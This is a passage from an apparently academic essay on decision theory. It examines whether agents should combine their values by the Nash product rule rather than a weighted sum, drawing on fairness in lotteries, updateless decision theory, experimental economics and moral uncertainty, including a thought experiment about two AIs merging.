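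An agent that chooses afresh recalculates the weights, which makes the pump possible. Once it holds (1, 0.5), the second component has half as much as the first, so an extra unit for it counts twice as much. The agent pays to give the second component another chance, and if the second component wins the flip, the first then has the larger weight.

The fixed weights leave the two original options tied, so an agent guided only by those weights could ignore the coin and always take the first option. Always taking the first option scores only 0.5, so the agent also has to remember its policy.

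An updateless agent can satisfy all four axioms, including independence, by ranking policies by their expected utility. An updateless agent that follows the product rule violates independence when it ranks policies, but it doesn't later pay to undo the policy it has adopted.

This stability creates a problem in games. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which Machina's approach conflicts with backward induction, the method of solving a game by working out the last move first. Backward induction requires each player to choose what is best from the current position onwards, and Machina rejects this requirement.

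### Which earlier standpoint counts?

Before the free flip is a natural standpoint for the agent with the coin, but there were earlier ones. Suppose that a year ago the same agent had an even chance of an outcome worth (1, 0), which it didn't get. A year before that, it had an even chance of an outcome worth (0, 1), and it didn't get that either. If it had got either outcome, today's choice would never have come up. The best choice between (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) now depends on how far back the agent goes. If p is the chance it gives the first option:

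| Standpoint | Expected utilities | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | (0.5 + 0.5p, 1 − 0.5p) | A fair coin flip |
| One year ago | (0.75 + 0.25p, 0.5 − 0.25p) | The second option for certain |
| Two years ago | (0.375 + 0.125p, 0.75 − 0.125p) | The first option for certain |

From last year's standpoint, the first component had already received a good chance of its best outcome, so the agent should now choose the option that is best for the second. From the standpoint of a year earlier, the agent must also count an even larger chance given to the second component, so it should now choose the option that is best for the first.

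Gustafsson objects to a resolute form of ex-ante prioritarianism on the grounds that the first point in a decision tree has no special significance, since a larger tree could always start earlier. Using the first choice each agent ever faced is less arbitrary, but it fails when two people are involved. If one person chooses after heads and another after tails, and neither has faced a choice before, together they will carry out the plan that is worse for everyone. Going back to the beginning of time gives everyone the same standpoint, but some people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had any expected well-being then.

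When the components are a single agent's own values, the agent's first choice is a better candidate, since the same agent makes all the later choices. But an agent can acquire new values after that first choice. Someone who first cares about family life at thirty had no such component when they made their first choice. To calculate that component's expected utility at that time, they would have to treat family life as a value they already held.

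*Geometric UDT*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, gives a more definite answer. It combines Nash bargaining with updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose its whole policy using its prior, the probabilities it had before seeing any evidence. The components are hypotheses about what is valuable. In the post's example, a machine superintelligence considers it equally likely that people value rainbows or that they value puppies, and it will soon learn which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Each hypothesis's utility function gives equal weight to what the machine would do in the world where that hypothesis is true and in the world where the other is true.

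| Policy | Value if rainbows matter | Value if puppies matter | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An ordinary updateless agent always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. *Geometric UDT* instead maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains. It measures each hypothesis's gain from a zero point, which is what that hypothesis would get from an agent that simply learned from the evidence. Always making rainbows leaves the puppy hypothesis 90 below its zero point, so that policy is inadmissible.

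In this example, the zero points alone determine what the agent does. No policy is better for both hypotheses than (100, 90), so the product of gains can't exceed 0, and the agent does what it would have done by learning from the evidence. The post also acknowledges that the rule would fail if two hypotheses were exactly opposed, since any gain for one is a loss for the other. Every admissible policy would then score 0, however large its gains for the remaining hypotheses.

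According to *Geometric UDT*, its agent is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, unlike Garrabrant's. The policy it chooses maximizes expected utility under what the post calls a fair prior, which differs from the agent's honest prior. The agent bargains once to settle how much each hypothesis counts and can then maximize expected utility without bargaining again, but it gives up the strict preference for a coin flip over tied options.

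### Plans that nobody made

A resolute agent keeps to a plan it actually made. Garrabrant's couple would go further and follow the plan they would have made, even if they had been sure of moving to California and had never discussed what to do if they didn't.

To answer, the spouses need to estimate how likely California was, a probability they never assigned. With the utilities used earlier, the best fallback is Atlanta if that probability was above about 11%, and Boston if it was below. Looking back, the spouses could honestly disagree about it, and each would have a reason to favour the estimate that leads to their own city. They would also have to decide which other lost chances count, such as jobs that Bob never applied for.

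The couple can avoid these questions by keeping only to plans they made, but their choice then depends on something that seems irrelevant. Two couples with the same preferences and the same bad luck could end up in different cities because only one had discussed the fallback. Deliberate coin flips don't have this problem, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two jobs knows the odds and has already decided what each result will mean. The case for refusing a second flip is therefore stronger than the case for letting every past piece of luck affect present choices.

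### Why honour a chance that did not come off?

Even with a clear plan and standpoint, the agent needs a reason to act on odds that no longer apply, and Gustafsson doubts that it has one. In the case with the two lopsided options, a resolute agent that sees heads chooses (1.7, 0.5) over (1, 1). It knows what each component will get, and it gives the larger share to the component that is already better off. Prioritarians wanted to avoid this kind of choice, as did anyone who adopted the product rule to stop one value from doing well at another's expense.

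Gustafsson's own objection to the plan of always compromising uses current odds, because it assesses the plan before the coin lands. Both lopsided options are still possible then, and the plan is worse in expectation for both components. So the agent has a good reason at the start to want to be resolute, but that reason doesn't yet give it a reason to be resolute after heads.

Bradley and Stefánsson try to give the agent a reason to follow the coin. In their example, an agent can give a good to one person outright, or pay a small cost to toss a coin between two others. After the toss, the agent could avoid the cost by giving the good to the first person. They argue that the agent should still follow the coin, because having a chance is a benefit in itself, and ignoring the result would take that benefit away. An agent who sees this in advance can expect to follow through, so resoluteness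 and foresight lead to the same choice.

Their argument works only if a chance is valuable in itself. The product rule doesn't assume that, and once the coin has landed, the component gets nothing extra from the chance it lost. An agent that does count a chance as a benefit has to include that benefit in the outcomes, as in the earlier proposal for Alice and Bob.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers another defense of agents like this one. If an agent values lotteries for their own sake, and not just for their possible outcomes, then doing badly in a sequence of choices doesn't show that it is irrational. This could justify an agent that accepts lower utilities to give its components balanced prospects. It does less to justify an agent that keeps paying for new flips, because the first flip already gave both components the same prospects for free.

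## Can a chance of being satisfied be fair treatment for a value?

When two people need the same thing and only one can have it, many people would rather draw lots than pick someone. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, imagine a hospital with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. It would be equally good for either patient to get the kidney, but it seems better if the one who goes without had a fair chance of it. Preferring a lottery here has the same form as preferring to toss a coin between the two jobs, so fairness is an obvious way to defend the product rule. The defence depends on what makes the lottery fair to the patients, and on whether that also applies to one person's values.

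### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

The judgement about the kidney goes back to an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, considers a government that can either give an indivisible good to the first of two identical people or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. If the government is indifferent about who gets the good, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between these options too. Diamond objected that only the coin gives the second person a "fair shake". With utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), this is the choice between the two jobs, with people in place of values.

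In *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, Harsanyi (1975) denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He added that even if they did, a government wouldn't need to hold any, because accidents of birth and life history already distribute advantages at random. Epstein and Segal quote him asking why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature." One of his examples is a policy of randomly reshuffling everyone's genes through genetic engineering. If lotteries made things fairer, this policy ought to be an improvement, but hardly anyone would think it better than leaving people's genes alone.

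Epstein and Segal answer that reshuffling the genes would be like tossing a coin again after it has landed. Everyone had a chance of the best genes before birth, but people no longer have equal claims to them afterwards, so another draw can make things worse. They add that utilitarianism handles the example badly, since it counts reshuffling the genes and leaving them alone as equally good.

This answer saves Diamond's principle but makes it harder to apply. Suppose a country must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. Always drafting the green-eyed person looks unfair, but nature assigned the eye colours at random, so viewed from before their birth, that rule is a lottery too. Epstein and Segal accept this, and their axioms favour some randomization, whether natural or artificial. The country needs a coin only if it is still indifferent about whom to draft, and the axioms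 don't settle whether it is. By the same reasoning, the person with two job offers could treat the order in which the letters arrived as the coin flip.

### Claims and surrogates

The philosopher John Broome explains why a lottery is fair. In his theory, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, not merely when it would be useful to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and it is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, "or indeed none at all." When the good can't be divided, nobody can satisfy the claims in proportion. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, explains that Broome then thinks fairness requires a weighted lottery as a surrogate, so that even the loser gets a chance at the good in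 proportion to the strength of their claim.

This resembles the product rule, but that rule makes the odds between the two jobs match the weights only in special cases.

A larger difference is that Broome treats a surrogate as second best. A third job certain to be worth ½ to research and ½ to family life would satisfy both values in the outcome itself, so on his account it should be fairer than tossing a coin between the original jobs, whereas the product rule ranks the two equally.

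Broome also treats fairness as one consideration to weigh against others. Someone who agrees with him can toss a coin for an item and still refuse a device that would destroy the item 99 times out of 100, because the gain in fairness isn't worth the loss. The product rule has no separate setting for how much fairness is worth, so the zero points, weights and utilities determine how large a loss it allows.

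In an example from Epstein and Segal, the product rule treats a chance of getting a good as full compensation for not getting it. Two people need a single unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money to distribute, and a person gets 2 from one unit and 3 from both. A society that ranks lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities should toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 7, for a score of 49. If the society instead planned to give both units of money to whoever loses the toss, each would expect 6.5, for a score of 42.25.

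So the best plan gives the loser no more money than the winner, because the lost chance already counts as the loser's share. This might surprise anyone who tosses coins out of concern for the loser. Once the coin has landed, splitting the money leaves the winner with 12 and the loser with 2, while giving it all to the loser would leave the winner with 10 and the loser with 3.

### A coin that nobody sees

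After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. Epstein and Segal quote the judge at his trial, who said that lots would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing, and that nothing else could guard against partiality. These are separate reasons, and only the first, equal footing, could justify the product rule.

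Peitler argues that much of a coin's appeal comes from reasons that don't support the rule, and describes three. First, people may care about the procedure, since losing a public toss can hurt less than being passed over, and winning can feel better when the other person had a chance too. Second, a coin is an obvious way to break a tie, but an arbitrator who uses it that way is indifferent between the options and doesn't prefer the toss to either. Third, a coin prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. An expected-utility maximizer can toss a coin for any of these reasons.

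A public coin toss might make both people feel better. To remove that effect, Peitler proposes imagining that an unbiased arbitrator tosses the coin in secret, so that the two people learn who gets the item but not how the arbitrator decided. Someone who still strictly prefers the secret toss to choosing a person directly has the preference that the product rule requires and the independence axiom forbids.

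Peitler doubts that this preference is worth giving up the axiom for, and thinks an arbitrator can be fair by giving everyone equal consideration, even if their expected outcomes are unequal. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association as an example, since it requires its arbitrators to be fair but advertises that they decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

Secrecy removes the feeling of unfair treatment, but someone can suffer an injustice without knowing it, so the test is not decisive. If a doctor secretly gives the kidney to a friend, the other patient is treated unfairly even if they never find out. But Peitler's arbitrator picks a name for no reason at all, which favours nobody, and to anyone who can't predict the choice, it is as uncertain as a coin flip. Diamond's side therefore has to rely on the belief that a patient with an objective 50% chance gets something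 that a patient facing an arbitrary choice does not. Some people believe this, but it is a much narrower belief than the general feeling that drawing lots is fair.

### What people choose in experiments

Miao and Zhong (2018), in *Probabilistic social preference*, test how people randomize when someone else's payment is at stake. The "Machina's Mom" of the paper's subtitle is a mother who tosses a coin to decide who gets a single treat. Each participant chose between two allocations of money to themselves and an anonymous partner by setting the chance of one of them, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. In one choice, the options were $20 for the participant and nothing for the partner, or the reverse.

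Many participants randomized. Confusion explains little of this, since only five people randomized between $10 for each person and nothing for either. But 86 participants (54.8%) chose as if they cared only about their own money. Unlike Machina's mother, the participants could receive the money themselves, so a 70:30 gamble could as easily be a compromise between greed and generosity as a wish to treat two people fairly.

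The experiment also tested whether people care only about each person's expected payment, as the product rule would imply if utility were proportional to money. In two of the choices, the participant received nothing either way. One offered the partner $20 or nothing, and 42.7% of participants gave the partner at most a 50% chance of the $20, an expected payment of $10 or less. If they cared only about expected payments, they should have chosen a certain $10 in the other choice, which offered the partner $20 or $10. Only 22.3% of participants did. In a second experiment, the figures were 48.9% and 18.4%. This suggests that many people don't judge lotteries by expected payments alone, although participants who cared only about their own money had no reason to be consistent across these two choices.

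*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to Diamond's case. Participants divided lottery tickets between two other people, one of whom sometimes already had more tickets than the other. Before the draw, participants tended to even out the totals. Once the earlier tickets could no longer win, they tended to divide their own equally. For example, if one recipient started with four tickets and the participant had six to give, a participant following this pattern would give that recipient one and the other five before the draw, but would give each three once the original four could no longer win.

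This switch from judging fairness ex ante, before the chance event, to judging it ex post, after the event, was the most common pattern. Participants who switched acted like an agent that applies the product rule again after the event, whereas an updateless agent would keep the split of one and five. To check whether the switch was a failure to stick to a plan, Andreoni and colleagues tested whether participants wanted to commit in advance and what they planned for each contingency. They found strong support for a different explanation, that people are consistent over time but care about more than final results.

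Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, report that most of their participants also sought fairness ex ante. Inequality ex post, which the product rule ignores, also changed how much risk most of them took.

People can also like randomizing for reasons unrelated to fairness. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen find that a sizable fraction of people randomize in every kind of choice they studied, even when one option gives a better chance of a good result however one ranks the others. Together, the experiments make it likely that many people care about other people's chances. They give little support to the product rule in particular, and none asked people to divide chances among their own values.

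### Does a value have a claim?

Garrabrant used a married couple to defend the rule because a couple makes the desire for fairness easier to understand, but Garrabrant thinks individuals can also sensibly treat their different types of preferences this way. When a reader objected to describing a couple as having preferences, Garrabrant asked whether the reader thought Bob could have them and, if so, what made Bob different. If a couple can be an agent that is fair to its members, a person with conflicting aims might be able to be fair to those aims.

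The best argument that a chance can be fair treatment for a value starts from Diamond's example, which assumes only that each of the two people would be better off in expectation with a half chance of the good than with none. They don't need to have feelings about the coin or even know about it. Research is in the same position in the choice between the two jobs, since its expected utility is ½ under the coin flip and 0 under job B. If a chance can be fair treatment for someone who never learns of it, then a value's inability to feel grateful or resentful can't be what rules out treating it fairly in this way.

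Many values also involve other people. Family life matters to someone partly because of a partner and children, who do have claims on that person's time. The donor James, who was unsure whether to give to poverty or animal welfare, has a similar reason to take both moral theories seriously. If animal suffering turns out to matter greatly and he has given everything to poverty, the animals will have had no chance of his help. If he flips a coin, those with the strongest claims will have had a chance of his help, whichever theory is true.

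One argument against is that research has no claim to fair treatment, because nobody owes it anything as they can owe something to a kidney patient. The losing patient also gets nothing from the other patient's recovery, whereas a person who takes the research job loses family time but gains the work that makes up for it. John Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism applies to a whole society a way of weighing gains against losses that is reasonable for one person. Rejecting the weighted-sum rule for societies on these grounds does not by itself give a reason to reject it for a single life.

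Peitler's test is harder to pass when a lottery is between values than when it is between people. A coin flip between research and family life is always secret in the relevant sense, because neither value can observe the procedure. The person choosing can observe it, and might feel less guilty about neglecting their family after a fair toss, but that is an ordinary benefit to the person. Someone might also have good reason to use a coin to avoid talking themselves into the more glamorous job, but this doesn't support the product rule, which takes the weights and utilities as already correct.

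The half chance doesn't support the product rule either. Moving from job B to the coin flip gives research as much as it takes from family life, and the product rule ranks the coin flip higher only because it gives more weight to a gain for the value with lower expected utility. Neither value's own scale supports this extra weight, since equal gains in probability count equally on each scale. The weight has to come from a principle about how to distribute satisfaction among values, which fairness was supposed to supply.

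For people, Bradley and Stefánsson suggest a way around this. A patient may value a half chance of a kidney at more than half a kidney. If each patient values it at 0.6 of a kidney, the lottery has a total value of 1.2, and someone who adds up the benefits will hold the lottery. But on the most commonly defended alternatives to expected utility theory, a cautious patient would value a half chance at less than half, perhaps 0.4. The total is then only 0.8, which favours giving the kidney away outright. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that these theories can support the lottery only with quite specific and seemingly ad hoc assumptions. They get better results from a theory in which people can care about chances for their own sake.

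That explanation is plausible for a patient, who may want their life to count when others make the decision, but it is hard to extend to research. If the value lies in making discoveries, a chance of making them matters only because it might lead to some.

Moral theories raise a further problem, because a credence isn't the strength of a claim. Someone who is 50% sure that animals have strong claims need not think that they have claims of half that strength. If the theory is false, those claims don't exist, and ignoring them wrongs nobody. Under Broome's principle, people should satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so extending it to the probability of claims would require another premise. A defender can add that nobody should take the whole risk of ignoring a real claim, but this is a principle about caution, and the people and animals it protects would still get nothing in half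 of the cases.

Fairness therefore gives the product rule some support when its components stand for separate beings who might have claims. The comparison with people is weak when the components are two of one person's ambitions. Someone who gave up music for law may say they never gave music a chance, but they usually mean they didn't spend enough time on it, not that they should have tossed a coin.

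### Writing fairness into the outcomes

Fairness might also explain the preference for a coin flip without violating the independence axiom. Broome proposes describing outcomes in more detail, an idea Bradley and Stefánsson discuss. If a lottery is better because it is fair, "the first patient gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "the first patient gets the kidney without a draw" are different outcomes. Suppose a transplant is worth 1 and treating the other patient unfairly takes away 0.2. Giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 0.8, while the fair lottery is worth 1 whoever wins. An expected-utility maximizer prefers the lottery, and the axiom holds because the lottery is no longer a mixture of the two options without a draw.

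This explains well why someone can reasonably prefer a lottery between patients. It also explains why Machina's mother tosses only once, since giving the treat to the winner of a fair toss is already fair. But the four axioms apply to every lottery over outcomes, including one that leads with certainty to "the first patient wins a draw in which each patient had a 50% chance". No such lottery can exist, because a patient who is certain to win doesn't have a 50% chance. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but say it remains unclear whether anyone can redescribe them this way without contradictions.

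Finer descriptions can also make the axiom empty. In the choice between the two jobs, taking job A with probability p scores p(1 − p) under the product rule. We could describe the possible results as "job A after a draw with odds p" and "job B after a draw with odds p", and give each a utility of p(1 − p). Because both results have the same utility, the expected utility of every coin flip now equals its score. This works for any way of scoring lotteries, whether or not it concerns fairness, because we can always write a lottery's score into each of its outcomes. Even an agent that preferred 37% chances to all others would count as an expected-utility maximizer, so the axiom would rule out nothing.

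Broome avoids this by counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfair treatment of the kidney patients is plausibly such a difference. For the person choosing between the two jobs, the work, the salary and the free evenings are the same whether a coin or a decision led to them. If the coin relieves some guilt, that relief belongs in the description of the outcome, and an expected-utility maximizer will toss the coin if the relief is worth the trouble. But the amount of relief need not follow p(1 − p), and it may be zero. If nothing else differs, then under Broome's restriction getting a job by coin and getting it by decision are the same outcome, and independence rules out strictly preferring the coin.

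A reader of Garrabrant's post proposed a simpler way to describe Alice and Bob's case, in which the couple uses Bob's utilities if he gets the job offer and Alice's if he doesn't. California is worth 1 to Bob, while Atlanta is worth 0.3 and Boston 0 to Alice. (The comment assigns the 0.3 to California, apparently by mistake.) With an 80% chance of an offer, planning on Atlanta as the fallback has an expected utility of 0.86, compared with 0.8 for Boston. The couple therefore chooses Atlanta, doesn't pay to switch later and satisfies independence.

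The proposal reproduces this plan but not the preferences behind it. If an offer had never been possible, Garrabrant's couple would choose Boston, but the proposal ranks Atlanta above Boston whenever there is no offer. Under the product rule, the better fallback depends on how likely California was, and a utility function that depends only on whether the offer came can't reflect that. Matching the rule would require a separate outcome for every probability of California.

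## What reasons are there to bargain among one's own values instead of adding them up?

Two agents can have good reason to settle on a coin flip even if neither cares about fairness. Wei Dai gives the example of two AIs, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its own item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or splitting the universe evenly.

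To avoid a war, the two AIs could hand over everything they own to a new AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities. The new AI would pursue whichever goal was likelier to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. With illustrative numbers, the chances of success are:

| | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The new AI makes paperclips | 0.91 | 0 |
| The new AI makes staples | 0 | 0.90 |
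| The new AI tosses a fair coin between the two goals | 0.455 | 0.45 |

The new AI would make paperclips, because 0.91 is more than 0.90. If the staple AI knows this in advance, it will refuse to merge, since it has a 40% chance of winning a war. Both AIs would accept the coin flip. Changing the weights in the sum doesn't help, because one AI gets nothing unless the weights make the two goals exactly equal, and then the new AI is indifferent between tossing the coin and always making paperclips.

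A new AI that follows the product rule strictly prefers the coin. The zero points have a clear meaning here, because they are what each AI could expect from a war. With these, the best chance for paperclips is about 49.8%. If the paperclip AI would win a war half the time and the staple AI 30% of the time, the best chance for paperclips rises to about 61%. Dai concludes that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard may be willing to merge only into an AI that isn't, so we need a broader definition of rationality.

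But the AIs can toss the coin before they build anything. They give up their resources, toss a coin that both trust, and then create an AI with the winner's utility function. Each gets the same chance as before, and the new AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. It has no reason to give anything up for another flip, because it has only the winner's goal. The AIs have to give up their resources before the toss, since otherwise the loser would fight rather than accept a chance of zero.

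Sometimes the two AIs don't need a coin. If each thinks its own goal has an even chance of turning out to be the easier one, both can accept a new AI that maximizes the sum. Which goal turns out to be easier then decides the outcome, as the coin would have. And if some compromise suited both AIs, they could agree on weights that would make the new AI choose it. In each case the two AIs bargain once, over what the new AI should want, and the new AI doesn't have to bargain afterwards.

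The argument is weaker still for one person's values. Research and family life are not and never were separate agents, so they can't fight a war or refuse to merge. The closest thing to a refusal is a plan that the person can't stick to. Someone who resolves to spend every waking hour on research, for example, may give up within a week. That is a practical reason to plan time for both, but not to flip a coin, because the coin could land on "research only", which is the plan they couldn't keep.

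### Doing without exchange rates

Adding up the verdicts of several moral theories requires an exchange rate that says how much a unit of value on one theory is worth on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say a possible advantage of the product rule is that it doesn't need one. But it does need a zero point for each theory. With two theories, that means choosing two zero points instead of one exchange rate, and changing either zero point can change the decision. The two AIs could estimate their zero points from their chances in a war. There is no similar way to find zero points for utilitarianism and common-sense morality, so choosing them is hard too.

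Someone could still find the second question easier, since they might have no idea how to compare the badness of a broken promise with the badness of animal suffering, but a fair idea of what would count as a total loss on each theory. But some philosophers avoid direct comparisons between theories while keeping the sum. They choose the units by a formula, for instance by stretching each theory's scale until its utilities have the same range or the same standard deviation over the available options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this method as the product rule's main rival. An option that nobody would take can change the units under this method, as it can change the zero points under the product rule.

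Doing without exchange rates also discards information that people often want to use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who likes vegetarian food almost as much as meat, and who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. It seems sensible to skip the meat, because very little is at stake under the first theory and a great deal is under the second. But if the meal is the only decision and each theory's zero point is its worse option, the product rule recommends eating meat with a probability of 60%. It would recommend the same if meat were only slightly distasteful under the second theory.

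The same indifference to size can be a strength when the stakes are enormous according to one theory. In another example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. She then reads that about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, more than a billion times the number of humans. Their numbers more than make up for her tiny credence that they can suffer, so she devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to helping them, while remaining almost certain that this is worthless. Philosophers call this kind of conclusion fanatical.

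Suppose Heiyau's credence is one in a million, and each theory's utility is proportional to the time she spends on its favoured cause. If each theory assigns zero utility to its worst option, then under the product rule she would spend a millionth of her time on insects, or about seven seconds in a working year of 2,000 hours.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer the sum, and they think fanaticism is the most plausible reason to resist it. This reason isn't decisive, because badly placed zero points can make the product rule fanatical too, and philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism will be too timid, because it will sometimes refuse a tiny drop in the probability of success in return for an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff.

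### Keeping a share for smaller values

When two goals are measured in the same units and only one can succeed, a weighted sum gives everything to the goal with the larger weight, even if the split is 51 to 49. Garrabrant thinks each goal should keep some influence in proportion to its weight. His example is someone who is two thirds committed to saving the world and one third to playing video games. The person first resolves to spend all their time on saving the world, because two thirds is more than one third. The resolution doesn't last, and they end up spending two thirds of their time on saving the world and one third on games, which is the split the product rule gives.

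The person then has a cleverer idea. They don't know how much influence they will turn out to have over the world's fate, so they could plan to work hard if they have a lot and play games if they have little. Garrabrant models this with five equally likely situations. An hour of work in the second situation does twice as much good as in the first, an hour in the third does three times as much, and so on. If $p_i$ is the share of time spent working in situation i, the product rule maximizes

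$$(p_1+2p_2+3p_3+4p_4+5p_5)^2\,(5-p_1-p_2-p_3-p_4-p_5)$$

The solution is to play all the time in the first two situations and work all the time in the other three. Compared with always working two thirds of the time, this plan does more good and allows more play on average. But the person never plays in three of the five situations.

Garrabrant objects that this misdescribes the desire to play. A person who wants to save the world may care equally about every situation they could have been in, but a person who wants to play video games wants to play them in the situation they are actually in. Before learning which situation that is, they would choose a little play in every situation over a larger total concentrated in a few. Garrabrant therefore replaces the single gaming component with five, one for each situation, each with a weight of 1/15. The best share of time to spend working in situation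 i is then 1 − 1/i.

| Situation | Always two thirds | One gaming component | Five gaming components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Total good done | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Total play | 1.67 | 2 | 2.28 |

The last plan does as much good as always working two thirds of the time, with more play overall and some play in every situation. This result is attractive, but it depends on counting one desire as five. Gaming has a total weight of one third in both versions, so this is the earlier problem of whether research is one value or two. Garrabrant has a better answer than most, because he bases the count on what the desire is about.

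But that answer causes a problem for coin flips. Suppose the person tosses a coin to decide whether to work all the time or play all the time. If their desire to play is about the situation they are actually in, it also applies when the coin lands on work, and in that situation they never play. If that situation had its own gaming component, the component would be zero, and so would the whole product. So Garrabrant's reason for protecting the smaller value supports dividing time in every situation, and applied consistently, it rules out the coin flip that the product rule was supposed to favour.

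A reader of Garrabrant's posts suggested another reason to multiply, which is that some values are useless without each other. Suppose someone needs two pieces to complete a puzzle. If the chances of finding each piece are independent, the chance of completing the puzzle is the product of those chances. Many goals work this way, at least roughly. For example, a restaurant needs both good food and customers, and excellent food doesn't make up for having no customers.

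But someone with this kind of goal shouldn't toss a coin either. Suppose one plan always finds the first piece and never the second, while another plan does the reverse. A fair coin flip between the plans gives each piece a 50% chance of being found, so the product rule scores it at ¼. The real chance of completing the puzzle is 0, because the person finds only one piece whichever way the coin lands. The right answer comes from multiplying within each outcome and then averaging, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

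### Splitting a budget

Hedging is the most familiar reason not to let one value decide everything. James, the donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, may not want to bet his whole budget on one moral theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that many people in his position feel strongly inclined to split the money. A weighted sum can explain splitting if each extra dollar does less good than the one before. If every dollar does the same amount of good, maximizing the sum means giving everything to one cause, unless the two causes tie, when any split is equally good. Under the product rule, James should still split the money. With 60% credence in the theory that favours poverty relief, and zero points at the worst options, he should give 60% to poverty.

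As mentioned earlier, the product rule rates tossing a coin for all of the money as highly as splitting it. It would therefore rate giving James's whole budget to poverty with a probability of 60% as highly as splitting the budget. This is a problem for a donor who splits to avoid betting everything on one theory, because the lottery is such a bet. The earlier example with two states of the world has the same problem. The rule treats act *a* as safer than act *b*, although in each state *a* favours one theory over the other by as much as *b* does.

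Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the rule can rate an action that will, on every theory, end either extremely well or extremely badly as highly as one that is safe on every theory. A defender can fairly reply that adding has the same feature. Each theory's utilities already reflect how it treats risk, so if the gamble and the safe action have equal expected utility on every theory, the weighted sum also ranks them equally. But this reply doesn't make hedging a reason to multiply. If James wants some of his money to reach each cause for certain, that wish doesn't affect the product rule's ranking.

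In Null's *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, more than 200 real donors chose how to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, although these had similar aims. They did so even when one had a better matching rate than another, so the causes received less money than they could have. This fits the product rule, under which a better matching rate would only change a component's units, but it also fits donors who simply enjoy giving to each charity.

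In *Using Coin Flipping to Increase Charity Giving*, Zhang and Zhong describe a field experiment with 1,464 people in Singapore who had each earned five Singapore dollars by answering a survey. They could keep the money or give it to a charity for Alzheimer's disease or one for diabetes. When people had to pick the charity themselves, 52.7% donated. When they could also let a coin pick it, 63.5% donated, and 24.3% chose the coin. Offering a coin made no difference to how many people gave when one charity's donations were matched, which made the choice easier. No study here asked donors to choose between splitting a sum and flipping a coin for all of it, but this one comes close.

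In a follow-up with 106 students, Zhang and Zhong also asked how someone should divide a million dollars between the two charities. The more evenly students divided it, the more likely they were to have used the coin in the hard choice. So people who are inclined to split seem to accept a coin when they can't split, which slightly weakens Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's doubt. But nobody offered the students a real split, and only about a quarter of those who explained why they had used the coin mentioned anything like equity. Most mentioned indecision, and a coin can help an undecided donor act even if flipping it isn't better than both of the charities.

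### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgements about compromise agree more with a sum or a product. They asked participants in the United States to imagine a local health department choosing among three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits, and participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, the first proposal below has the larger total and the second has the larger product:

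| Saving per visit for each group | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $101, $101 | $203 | 10,201 |
| $51, $51, $51 | $153 | 132,651 |

Moore and colleagues used charts to make the numbers easier to grasp. An area chart made the proposal with the largest total look biggest, and a volume chart did the same for the one with the largest product. They recruited 102 participants for each of four conditions. In the scenarios where the two rules disagreed, each condition produced 216 answers:

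| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

The preference for the product is strong and, reassuringly, was strongest with the chart designed to represent the sum. Participants who saw no charts seem to have found the task hard, since they picked the proposal favoured by both rules only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

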